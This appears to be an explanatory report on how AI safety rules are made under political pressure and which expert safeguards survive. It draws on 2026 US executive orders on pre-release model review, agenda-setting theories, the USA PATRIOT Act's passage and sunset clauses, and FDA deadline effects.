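# How AI safety policy is made under rapid political pressure, and which expert safeguards survive

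## What counts as rushed policy, as an expert safeguard and as survival?

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how President Trump called off an executive order on May 21, 2026, about three hours before he was due to sign it. Under the order, AI developers could have given the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order, though the window had shrunk to 30 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

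AI safety policy is the body of laws, orders and agreements that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers have proposed protections for these models for years, and governments have taken them up in bursts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes two such bursts. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Union rushed to add generative models to its AI Act. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software flaws on its own, led a White House that disliked regulation to consider government review of new models. This report examines which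 of the researchers' protections become law in such moments, and how many still bind anyone a few years later.

### Rushed policy

Rushed policy is a rule whose makers skip or cut short the consultation, committee work or impact analysis that a rule of that kind normally gets. Consultation lets people outside the drafting team, including engineers, point out clauses that will not work. In committee, legislators question witnesses who disagree with each other and amend the text. An impact analysis is a written estimate of what the rule will cost and change. Calendar time alone is a poor measure of haste, because a long act can take a year and still reach the final vote with chapters that no committee examined. A parliament can also correct a misprint in a tax table in an afternoon without harm.

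A rushed policy can still go through every formal step, with less time for each. In Britain, a fast-tracked bill passes through all the normal stages in both Houses of Parliament on a shortened timetable, as the House of Lords Library explains in *Fast-tracking legislation*. Under the definition that the Lords Constitution Committee used in 2009, the government tells Parliament that a bill must pass swiftly, then uses its control of parliamentary time to get it through. The urgency is therefore a claim made by the side that wants the bill. The committee argued for fast-tracking only in exceptional circumstances, according to UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009). The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that less time to deliberate makes legal errors and unintended consequences more likely and gives the executive more power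 over the result.

European Commission departments normally have ten days to comment on each other's proposals, or 48 hours on a fast track. For a 2025 package that cut back companies' sustainability reporting, they had less than 24 hours, between a Friday night and a Saturday night, according to ESG Today's *EU Watchdog Says Commission Failed to Follow Procedures*. The EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints against its institutions, found that the shortcomings in that package and two other "urgent" proposals together amounted to maladministration (European Ombudsman, *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*). Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings in Commission's drafting* reports that one of the three, on migrant smuggling, had no impact assessment. The sustainability package removed duties from companies,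 which shows that rushed policy can take protections out of the law as well as add them.

A law can pass suddenly without being rushed. Legislators might spend three years drafting, holding hearings on and amending a bill, shelve it, and then pass it in the week after an accident, which can open a policy window (a short period in which a stalled rule can pass). The EU's AI Act, by contrast, was a long legislative project, but negotiators had to add one part in a hurry. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular provision was rushed than whether a whole law was.

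Executive orders don't fit the definition well because they have no committee stage to skip. Frazier and Rozenshtein complained about the cancelled order that the White House had no reliable process for working through disagreements over frontier AI. An order can also shift the rush to the agencies that carry it out. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for settling the hardest technical question, which was how dangerous a model's hacking abilities must be before the review applies to it.

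### Expert safeguards and their displacement

An expert safeguard is a protective requirement that comes from technical research or professional practice. Experts don't always agree on whether such a requirement is needed, and on AI they do not. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute an argument by seventeen academics that policymakers should hold "highly committal" rules to a high standard of evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requiring developers to test,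 document and report produces the missing evidence.

Ten safeguards recur in the proposals. Most of them are on Casper and colleagues' list of 15 regulatory goals.

- Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can, say, help someone make a biological weapon, so that its developer finds out before an attacker does.
- A safety framework, the developer's published plan for finding and managing severe risks, guards against precautions that the company improvises, or drops, as a release date approaches.
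- Incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority about serious safety failures within a set time, keeps one company's accident from happening again at another that never heard of it.
- Third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer does what its framework or the law requires, address the danger that companies overstate their own safety.
- Compute thresholds, quantities of training computation above which legal duties apply, keep the most powerful models from slipping past oversight without burdening every small developer.
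- Whistleblower protection stops employers from punishing the staff who see a danger that outsiders cannot.
- Pre-release review gives the government access to a model before release, which leaves time to patch the software flaws that criminals could use it to exploit.
- A shutdown requirement obliges the developer to keep the technical ability to stop a model, in case the model goes on doing damage after people have noticed.
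- Licensing, under which a developer needs official permission to train or release a model, keeps a company that cannot show adequate precautions from going ahead anyway.
- Liability rules make developers pay for the damage their models cause, because a company that bears none of the cost has reason to spend too little on preventing it.

The term "shutdown" can refer to requirements of very different strength. Casper and colleagues ask only that developers document whether they have a procedure for stopping their models. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. A roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a business group, goes further and would give government the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame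 and colleagues, 2026).

Unlike the other safeguards on the list, compute thresholds protect nobody directly. They determine who is subject to the other duties, so changes that look small can matter a great deal. The EU places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the American state bills mostly start at 10²⁶ and add a test of cost or revenue. Among the models whose training computation the research group Epoch AI had estimated by May 2026, CSIS counted three above 10²⁶ and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The same testing duty would therefore cover about eighteen of those models under the EU threshold and at most three under a typical state bill. Casper and colleagues concede that computation is a rough proxy for danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

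Displacement is the loss of expert influence over a rule's content. It happens when officials do not ask experts, ask them too late for the answer to matter, or listen and decide otherwise. A consultation that runs from Friday night to Saturday night is a fair example of asking too late. Displacement and the loss of a safeguard often occur together, but they can occur separately. A legislature in a hurry might copy an audit clause from another state's law without consulting any researchers, and its law would still contain the safeguard. It can also be unclear which experts were displaced. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen academics had ties to for-profit companies that their article did not disclose. Companies also employ many of the people who know frontier models best, so when a clause disappears after industry objects, one group of experts may have lost to another.

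### The four stages of survival

A safeguard survives if it lasts through four stages. It has to be in the final text that legislators vote on or an official signs, and that text has to be enacted. The safeguard then has to be implemented, which happens as agencies write guidance and hire staff, and developers start to comply. Finally, it has to withstand attempts at repeal, including amendments that keep its name but remove its content.

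Someone who looks only at a signed act can record a safeguard as a success even if it later fails, as an invented example shows. Nine days after a faulty AI system shuts down a network of hospitals, a country's parliament has a bill that requires every developer of a frontier model to hire an outside auditor once a year and send the findings to a regulator. Companies lobby against the clause, but the sponsor refuses to drop it and it stays in the final text. If the president vetoes the bill, the clause has passed the first stage and failed the second. If she signs it, the duty begins only once the regulator has published a list of approved auditors. Parliament gives the regulator no money to draw one up, so the list never appears and no company is audited. Three years later, when the hospital shutdown is half forgotten, a budget bill replaces the clause with a duty for companies to state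 on a website whether they use an auditor.

A safeguard can be weakened before a bill passes. In July 2025, California's legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to S.B. 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, but removed it before the final version, CSIS found. Developers there have to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Counting that as the survival of audits would overstate how many safeguards survived, since a company can comply by disclosing that it uses no outside evaluators. Changes of degree are harder to score. A review window of 30 days instead of 90 is still a review window, and whether it is long enough depends on how long the testing takes.

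### Legal forms, and how each comes undone

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind private companies and carry penalties. It is the most durable form available, though not permanent, because removing it takes another statute or a court ruling. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Some statutes contain a sunset clause, which makes all or part of them expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them.

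An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot change a statute, and the next president can revoke it by signing another order. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Agency rules are harder to undo. An agency can write binding rules only if Congress has authorized it to, and it must normally publish a draft and take public comments first. Withdrawing a rule requires much the same steps, so repeal is slow and can fail in court. However, Congress can strike down a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber, subject to the president's veto.

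A voluntary accord is the easiest to leave, because a company can just stop complying. Six technology companies signed one at the White House on September 29, 2026. They have since promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have an oversight committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but there is no penalty for missing those dates. Such promises may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

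Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A single clause in an act of Congress can end safeguards in many states without any of them repealing a law. Full preemption displaces all state law on a subject, whether stronger or weaker than the federal rule, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state laws. In late 2026, one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, proposed turning its bar on new state duties into a floor. Preemption must rest on valid federal authority, and up to November 2026 the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. EPIC contends that neither the president nor the agency has the power to preempt state law. Congress can undo preemption by amending its own law, but a state whose statute has lapsed or changed in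 the meantime would have to legislate again.

### Provisions that never reached a draft

All of this depends on comparing texts, so it reveals little about provisions that nobody wrote down. CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown authority or duties for companies that supply computing power, so the European record contains no defeat for either idea. In California, a senator put a shutdown duty into a bill, and the record contains its defeat. A simple count of defeats would make Europe look more receptive to shutdown requirements than California, even though the idea got further in California.

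Counting only the safeguards that reach a bill can greatly overstate the survival rate. If researchers propose ten safeguards, sponsors put four of them into a bill and three become law, then 75 percent of the safeguards in the bill survived, but only 30 percent of those the researchers proposed.

Published lists of expert proposals supply the missing starting point. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked their 15 goals against policy in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States. They marked one goal, a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, as absent in all seven, with no pending proposal for it in any of them. Its failure does not appear in any voting record. The record is even less complete for executive orders, because presidents do not have to publish their drafts. We know about the 90-day window in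 the May 2026 order because somebody leaked the text, and without the leak, 30 days would look like the drafters' original choice.

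## How does a stalled proposal become law within weeks?

When a proposal that has waited for years becomes law in a few weeks, its supporters have usually done most of the work long before, including drafting the text, finding sponsors and preparing answers to the obvious objections. They still need legislators' attention and a reason to hold the vote now. Political scientists have several explanations for how that attention arrives. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened American surveillance powers 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a good case for testing these explanations because records survive for almost every step.

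### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the multiple streams framework in a 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to explain why officials take up some issues and ignore others that look just as serious. He divided policymaking into three largely independent streams of activity.

The problem stream consists of conditions that officials might try to fix. Officials notice these conditions through indicators such as accident statistics, feedback on existing programs, or a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws public and official attention at the same moment. Statistics and program reviews often fail to attract attention by themselves, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021), so Kingdon thought most problems needed something more, such as a focusing event, to get noticed.

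The policy stream holds the proposals. Civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists write drafts and criticize each other's, and most drafts are dropped. Those that last tend to look workable and affordable to these specialists, who work on solutions whether or not anyone in power is worried about the problems they would solve.

The politics stream covers which party governs, what organized interests want, and the national mood, meaning what elected officials believe the public wants.

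A policy window opens when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics come together. Suppose naval engineers have spent six years promoting a bill to require better flood alarms on ferries, but a committee chairman has never scheduled it. Then a ferry sinks within sight of a large city, four months before an election. The public is alarmed, and legislators want to act before they face voters. The bill's sponsor presents the bill as the solution, and it passes in three weeks. Kingdon called people like this sponsor policy entrepreneurs because they invest time in an idea and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem.

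The window is usually too short to write a good bill from scratch, so the proposal that passes tends to be one that was already drafted. The law may therefore fit the disaster poorly. In the example, nobody has yet established whether alarms would have saved the ferry.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon's framework covers the moment of change better than the years of stalemate before it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from paleontology, where it describes species that stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

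In their explanation, a legislature can debate only a few issues at once, so it leaves the rest to specialized committees, agencies and the interest groups that deal with them. If these specialists agree on what the issue is about and keep others out, they have a policy monopoly, and policy changes only slightly from year to year. Evidence of problems can build up outside the monopoly without changing policy. When the issue reaches the whole legislature, members respond to years of neglected evidence all at once, so the change is large.

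Opponents of a monopoly can speed this up by changing the venue, the institution that decides the issue. In American civilian nuclear power, one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases, a single agency and a friendly joint committee of Congress controlled policy after the Second World War. Critics who could not win there took their case to the courts, other congressional committees and state regulators, where officials cared more about safety, the environment or electricity prices. Each success brought in new participants, who then raised the issue elsewhere, and the monopoly collapsed.

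The best-known evidence for the theory comes from government budgets. If officials adjusted spending smoothly as information came in, each year's change would be the sum of many small influences, and the changes would roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Jones, Baumgartner and James True tested this in *Policy Punctuations* (1998), using US federal budget authority from 1947 to 1995. They found more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and far more very large ones than a normal distribution would produce.

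Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Because of the fourth power, a change four standard deviations from the mean counts 256 times as much as a change one standard deviation from it, so a few very large changes raise kurtosis well above 3.

A distribution with many extreme values doesn't prove that attention caused them, since wars and recessions also change budgets suddenly. Comparing institutions is more persuasive. In 2003 Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen reported that kurtosis, a measure of extreme values, tends to rise with the difficulty of reaching a decision. It was lower for news coverage and congressional hearings, which one editor or chairman can start, than for budgets, which many people must agree on. This is what we would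 expect if obstacles hold back change until pressure overwhelms them.

### Which disasters lead to laws

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, made Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event measurable. As DeLeo and colleagues report, he required an event to be sudden and relatively rare, to cause or threaten harm to a particular area or community, and to become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, plausibly fits this definition. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will attract.

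Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that an organized community of experts made a large difference. Seismologists and engineers used hearings after earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. There was no comparable community for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief money. There were plenty of nuclear experts, but they were so divided over the industry that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to many hearings and comparatively little legislation.

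Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years before the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with ending the deadlock and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings, by contrast, repeatedly reach the agenda but seldom change the law. When an issue is bitterly contested, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's.

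DeLeo and colleagues write that suddenness, severity and a framing that narrows the range of solutions all make an event more powerful. Existing agencies and laws also affect whether anyone takes up the issue. They cite research finding that a single event rarely opens a policy window, and that change more often follows an accumulation of similar experiences. That finding fits poorly with Kingdon's remark that a disaster can bowl over everything in its way.

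A new law may also do little about the cause of a disaster. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland separates policy change from policy learning, according to a 2007 review of the same title. Legislators can respond to a disaster by giving more money to existing programs without examining why those programs failed. That response would still be a success if success were measured by counting the laws passed after disasters.

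### Procedures that save time

Getting a bill through Congress in weeks takes procedural shortcuts as well as attention. After the committee stage, each chamber normally debates the bill, and negotiators from both meet in a conference committee to settle differences between their versions. Leaders can shorten or skip each of these steps.

A sponsor can attach a proposal to a must-pass bill, usually one that funds the government, so colleagues cannot easily reject the proposal without holding up the whole bill. Two days after the September 11 attacks, senators attached the Combating Terrorism Act to a bill that funded the Commerce, Justice and State departments. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) reports that they received the text about 30 minutes before the debate and approved it after about 30 minutes of debate. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee,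 objected that no committee had held a hearing on it.

In the House of Representatives, the majority's leaders control the floor through the Rules Committee. The committee can propose a closed rule, which bans floor amendments and can also replace another committee's bill with a different text. The House normally needs a two-thirds vote to take up a rule on the day the Rules Committee reports it, but members can waive that requirement. Leaders can also use suspension of the rules, a procedure meant mainly for uncontroversial bills. It limits debate to 40 minutes and bans floor amendments, but the bill needs two-thirds of the votes to pass.

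The executive branch also has shortcuts. On September 23, 2001, President George W. Bush issued an executive order blocking the property of people and groups linked to terrorism, relying on a 1977 emergency powers law instead of a new vote in Congress. Agencies can skip the usual public comment period for "good cause" and issue an interim rule that applies immediately, often inviting comments afterward. The immigration service used an interim rule in September 2001 to double the time it could hold a non-citizen before deciding on charges, from 24 to 48 hours, with longer detention allowed in an emergency.

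### The USA PATRIOT Act

On the afternoon of the attacks, Bush told Attorney General John Ashcroft to make sure nothing like them could happen again. Ashcroft delivered a proposal to Congress on September 19, 2001. His staff had bypassed the usual review by other federal agencies, according to an account Wong cites. By September 21, at least three other texts were circulating: the Senate's rider, a backup bill from Representative Lamar Smith, and a bill from members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

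Drafts appeared this quickly because many of the ideas were old. At a House hearing on September 24, Representative Bob Barr, a conservative Republican, said the Justice Department had sought many of the powers before and failed to get them, and asked whether it was now taking advantage of an emergency (Los Angeles Times, 2001). The proposals had somewhat more outside support than Barr's question implies. Wong found that law enforcement officials had requested most of the provisions in the Senate's rider for years, but also that earlier terrorism commissions had recommended many of them. Some had passed the Senate a year and a half before.

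One of these powers concerned the pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials. The rider extended this power to internet traffic and let a single court order apply nationwide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that web addresses, unlike phone numbers, can reveal what someone is reading. Later texts kept the extension and prohibited capturing content. This met part of the objection but did not define where an address ends and content begins.

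The House Judiciary Committee postponed its vote by a week after members of both parties complained about the schedule, eWeek reported. On October 3, after more than six hours of debate, it approved its own version 36 to 0 (House Judiciary Committee, 2001). Its members had added several protections, including a clause that would end the new surveillance powers after two years.

The full House never voted on that version. On October 11 the Senate passed its own bill, 96 to 1, with debate limited to four hours. The next morning the House leadership brought up a closed rule that replaced the committee's text with a new one. Members had an hour to debate the bill and could not offer amendments. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975, PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), some members seemed to know little about the bill. Representative David Obey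 described it as 140 pages long, and Representative William Delahunt put it at 187. Several members said they had not had time to read it.

James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, replied that the Senate's text had been available for more than a week and that the recent changes came from his committee or from suggestions by both parties. But his staff wrote in the committee's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001) that House Republican leaders and administration officials had brokered the deal. The negotiators had to start from the Senate bill, bargain over a few major disputes, and drop committee provisions that the Senate bill lacked. The staff conceded that "this was not an ideal process" but considered most of the core provisions very similar to the committee's.

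| Provision | Committee bill, October 3 | House text, October 12 | Signed act, October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of new surveillance powers | After two years | After three years, with a possible two-year extension | On December 31, 2005, for 16 sections |
| Sharing secret grand jury evidence with intelligence agencies | Court must approve first | Officials notify the court afterward | Officials notify the court afterward |
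| Ban on using illegally intercepted electronic messages as evidence | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Role of foreign intelligence in a national security wiretap | Must be a "significant" purpose | Same | Same |

The wiretap row shows that some of the committee's work lasted. The law had required foreign intelligence to be the primary purpose of a wiretap of this kind, and the administration wanted it to be only one purpose among others. The committee's compromise went into the act unchanged. The two protections that gave courts more control were weakened or dropped, and the Senate's version had contained neither in the form the committee wanted.

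*Dreier Praises House Approval of Anti-Terrorism Bill* (Office of David Dreier, 2001) reports that the new text passed the House by 337 to 79. The two chambers still had different bills, but their leaders negotiated informally instead of convening a conference committee. Beryl Howell, then an aide to Leahy, wrote that the administration feared a conference would endanger the bill (cited in Wong). On October 24 the House suspended its rules and passed the resulting bill by 357 to 66, 75 votes more than the two-thirds it needed. The Senate agreed the next day by 98 to 1, and Bush signed the act on October 26.

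Kingdon's framework describes much of this well, since the attacks supplied the problem and the Justice Department had the proposals ready. Baumgartner and Jones's idea of venue change explains the morning of October 12, when the administration and House leaders moved the decision away from a committee that had included more people. This differs from Baumgartner and Jones's nuclear case, in which outsiders changed the venue to get into a closed group.

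### What happened to the sunset clauses

Sixteen sections of the act had an expiry date. The extension of pen registers to the internet was not among them, so it was permanent from the start. Leahy and four colleagues introduced a bill in 2003 to put an expiry date on more of the act, but Congress never passed it.

When the powers were due to expire, Congress extended them twice for a few weeks and then, in March 2006, made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. According to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, the administration gave Congress almost none of the details it needed to judge how the powers had worked. The expiry date therefore forced a vote without ensuring that Congress had the information to make an informed decision.

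Two sections of the USA PATRIOT Act kept an expiry date. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, section 215, allowed orders for business records and "any tangible thing," and librarians feared officials would use it to see what people borrowed. Congress put the same date on a "lone wolf" power from 2004, which covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group. All three were due to end on December 31, 2009 (Butler, 2009, *Reauthorizing the USA PATRIOT Act*).

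| Decision | New expiry date for the three powers |
|---|---|
| December 2009, in a defense spending act | February 28, 2010 |
| February 2010 | February 28, 2011 |
| February 2011 | May 27, 2011 |
| May 2011 | June 1, 2015 |
| June 2, 2015, one day after they lapsed, in the USA FREEDOM Act | December 15, 2019 |
| November 2019, in a stopgap spending act | March 15, 2020 |
| March 2020, no agreement between the chambers | The powers lapse |

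Congress changed little at the first four of these deadlines, and twice it attached an extension to a spending bill that members could hardly refuse. The exception was 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. An appeals court ruled that May that the section did not authorize this. Supporters of the program could not wait for the anger to pass, because the section was about to expire, and Congress ended the bulk collection through the USA FREEDOM Act. The sunset clause therefore had its greatest effect when a deadline coincided with new information.

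### Can the theories predict a law?

The September 11 attacks in 2001 led to three major laws at very different speeds, so the shock of the attacks does not by itself explain the timing. Congress passed a financial rescue for the airlines within two weeks. The PATRIOT Act took a little over six weeks. The airport security law, the one most obviously connected to the hijackings, took until November 19. The Senate had passed its version by 100 to 0 on October 11, but House Republicans resisted making baggage and passenger screeners federal employees.

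The delay is easy to explain afterward by saying that the politics stream was not ready, but it would have been hard to predict on October 11, when the Senate's unanimous vote suggested that the stream was ready. This is a serious weakness in the multiple streams framework. If the main evidence that a window was open is that a law passed, no outcome could prove the framework wrong. School shootings raise the same problem, because they draw attention and bills are ready, yet often no law passes.

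Kingdon answered that a ready proposal and a sympathetic government make change more likely when a problem appears, but don't guarantee it. He also pointed out that elections, budgets and expiring laws open some windows on a schedule. The PATRIOT Act's renewal dates, for example, were predictable years in advance, though what Congress would decide was not. In 2015 Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer went further and restated the framework as hypotheses that a study could refute.

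Baumgartner and Jones accept that they cannot predict a particular punctuation. Their theory describes the pattern across many decisions, much as a seismologist can estimate how often large earthquakes strike a region without predicting the date of each one. Budget data could have contradicted the theory but did not. This is a fair defense, but the theory is of little help in predicting whether a particular bill will pass this year.

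Birkland responded by measuring an event's features separately from its political results, so that researchers can count the failures as well as the successes. This approach has limits. DeLeo and colleagues found that the COVID-19 pandemic profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media, even though it lacked the suddenness and confined geography of a classic focusing event. Their work also suggests that a disaster that produces no law should not always count as a failure, since it can add to the experience that makes legislators act after the next one.

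## How is expert advice pushed aside when time is short?

On October 12, 2001, members of the House of Representatives had one hour to debate a rewritten PATRIOT Act that several of them had not read. Outside experts had no chance to comment on it. Haste excludes experts most obviously in this way, but they can also lose influence over a rule after months of consultation. Displacement has at least five routes:

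- Officials leave no time to consult.
- They redefine the problem, so that another profession's knowledge counts.
- They pick experts who will justify a decision they have already made.
- They give private access to a few interested parties.
- Experts disagree, and politicians choose the advice they prefer.

### No time to consult

US agencies seek public comment on proposed rules partly to collect information from subject-matter experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal for comment. Most major rules have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year.

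GAO's sample contained 123 major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies invited comments on 77 of them afterward, but never published a follow-up rule for 26 of those. Agencies that did answer comments often improved their rules. Some of the omissions were probably harmless, though, because Congress had already dictated what the rule must contain and comments could have changed little.

Lack of time also affects the work of an agency's own experts. US agencies must write an economic analysis of their most expensive rules, and reviewers had scored the quality of these analyses on a fixed list of criteria. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* (2014), by Jerry Ellig and Christopher Conover, uses these scores to compare ordinary rules with interim rules on two presidential priorities, homeland security under George W. Bush and health insurance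 under Barack Obama.

The analyses of these hurried priority rules were significantly worse. The combination of a president's interest and a tight deadline seemed to account for this, rather than either one alone. This may be because economists have little incentive to compare alternatives when the president has already chosen one and the rule is due in weeks. However, the scores measure the quality of a document, and a badly analyzed rule can still turn out well.

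### A redefined problem

Policymakers can pay attention to only one of many ways of understanding an issue, as Cairney explains in *Practical Lessons from the Study of Agenda Setting*. The one they settle on determines whose advice seems relevant. Legislators who think of AI as a race with China will call defense officials and economists, while those who think of it as a product that might fail dangerously will call safety engineers. A dramatic event can change their understanding overnight, and they may then stop consulting the people who spent years studying the old problem.

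*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories are more effective than expert information with American state legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, some offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control messages only described the think tank. The emails also framed AI as either a technological competition or an ethical issue. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

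Every email included a webinar invitation. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, the equivalent figures would be 128 for expert information and 134 for stories. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories were just as effective as expert information. The ethical framing also worked as well as the economic one.

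Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more often, so the offices with the least access to information were harder to reach. Legislatures in states that had not yet legislated on AI also responded more often. But the experiment measured attention to an email when no vote was imminent, so we can't infer from it which kind of information legislators would rely on in the week after an accident.

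In a study of 158 interest groups across 65 policy issues, Stevens and Willems (2024) found that groups had more influence over the European Commission's agenda when they stressed how much support their position had than when they stressed expert information. The size of the advantage depended partly on how prominent the issue was.

A slower process with a dedicated committee can still leave out researchers' concerns. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to examine AI and 18 had published reports. It coded all 18 and compared the risks in them with an established catalog of AI risks from academic research. The committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks in every sector, and their discussions of risk were mostly brief and only partly matched the catalog. The comparison is slanted because the researchers work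 in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and judged the reports partly by their own field's concerns. Still, these committees had time to consult, so lack of time can't fully explain why researchers' concerns are left out.

### Chosen experts, private access and open disagreement

Officials sometimes commission research to look competent or cite it to support a position they already hold. Christina Boswell, a political scientist, describes both uses in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Union. She calls the first use legitimizing, which doesn't depend on what the research finds, and the second substantiating. Both are symbolic, in contrast to instrumental use, in which research helps officials choose or adjust a policy.

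These uses can be hard to tell apart from outside because they all produce reports with footnotes, but the order of events helps. If a minister announces a ban in March and appoints an expert panel in April to design it, the panel can influence the details but has little chance of advising against the ban. Time pressure encourages this order, since politicians often have to announce a response to a crisis before anyone can study it.

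A few people with private access to a decision-maker may change or block a text that others spent months negotiating. Phone calls stopped the AI order of May 2026, for example. Such people may know the technology well, but nobody who disagrees gets to check their claims. They have more influence when time is short because there is no later hearing where others could reply.

Politicians have more freedom when experts disagree, as nuclear specialists did after Three Mile Island. A government that has already made its decision needs only one expert who agrees with it. In a slower process, specialists can sometimes work out whether they disagree about the facts or only about the remedy. When legislators have only a few days, they may hear two qualified experts contradict each other and reasonably conclude that the science doesn't settle the question and the choice is theirs.

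### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Researchers can rarely measure whether haste made a law worse, because legislators pass each law once and there is no slower version to compare it with. Drug approvals offer a better test because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes many similar decisions, and safety problems become visible afterward.

The deadlines came from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of applications within a set time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, and for most others 12 months at first and ten after 1997. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff. Many other deadlines carry no such penalty. Sylvester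 (2024) reports that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, over half of those in the data.

Deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a priority drug in each month, if it had not already done so. Under the six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law. When the target for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak for those drugs moved too.

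The effect on safety is much less certain. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved near the deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA said it could not replicate their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records.

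| | Drugs approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety problems, original figures (March 2008) | 14% | 3% |
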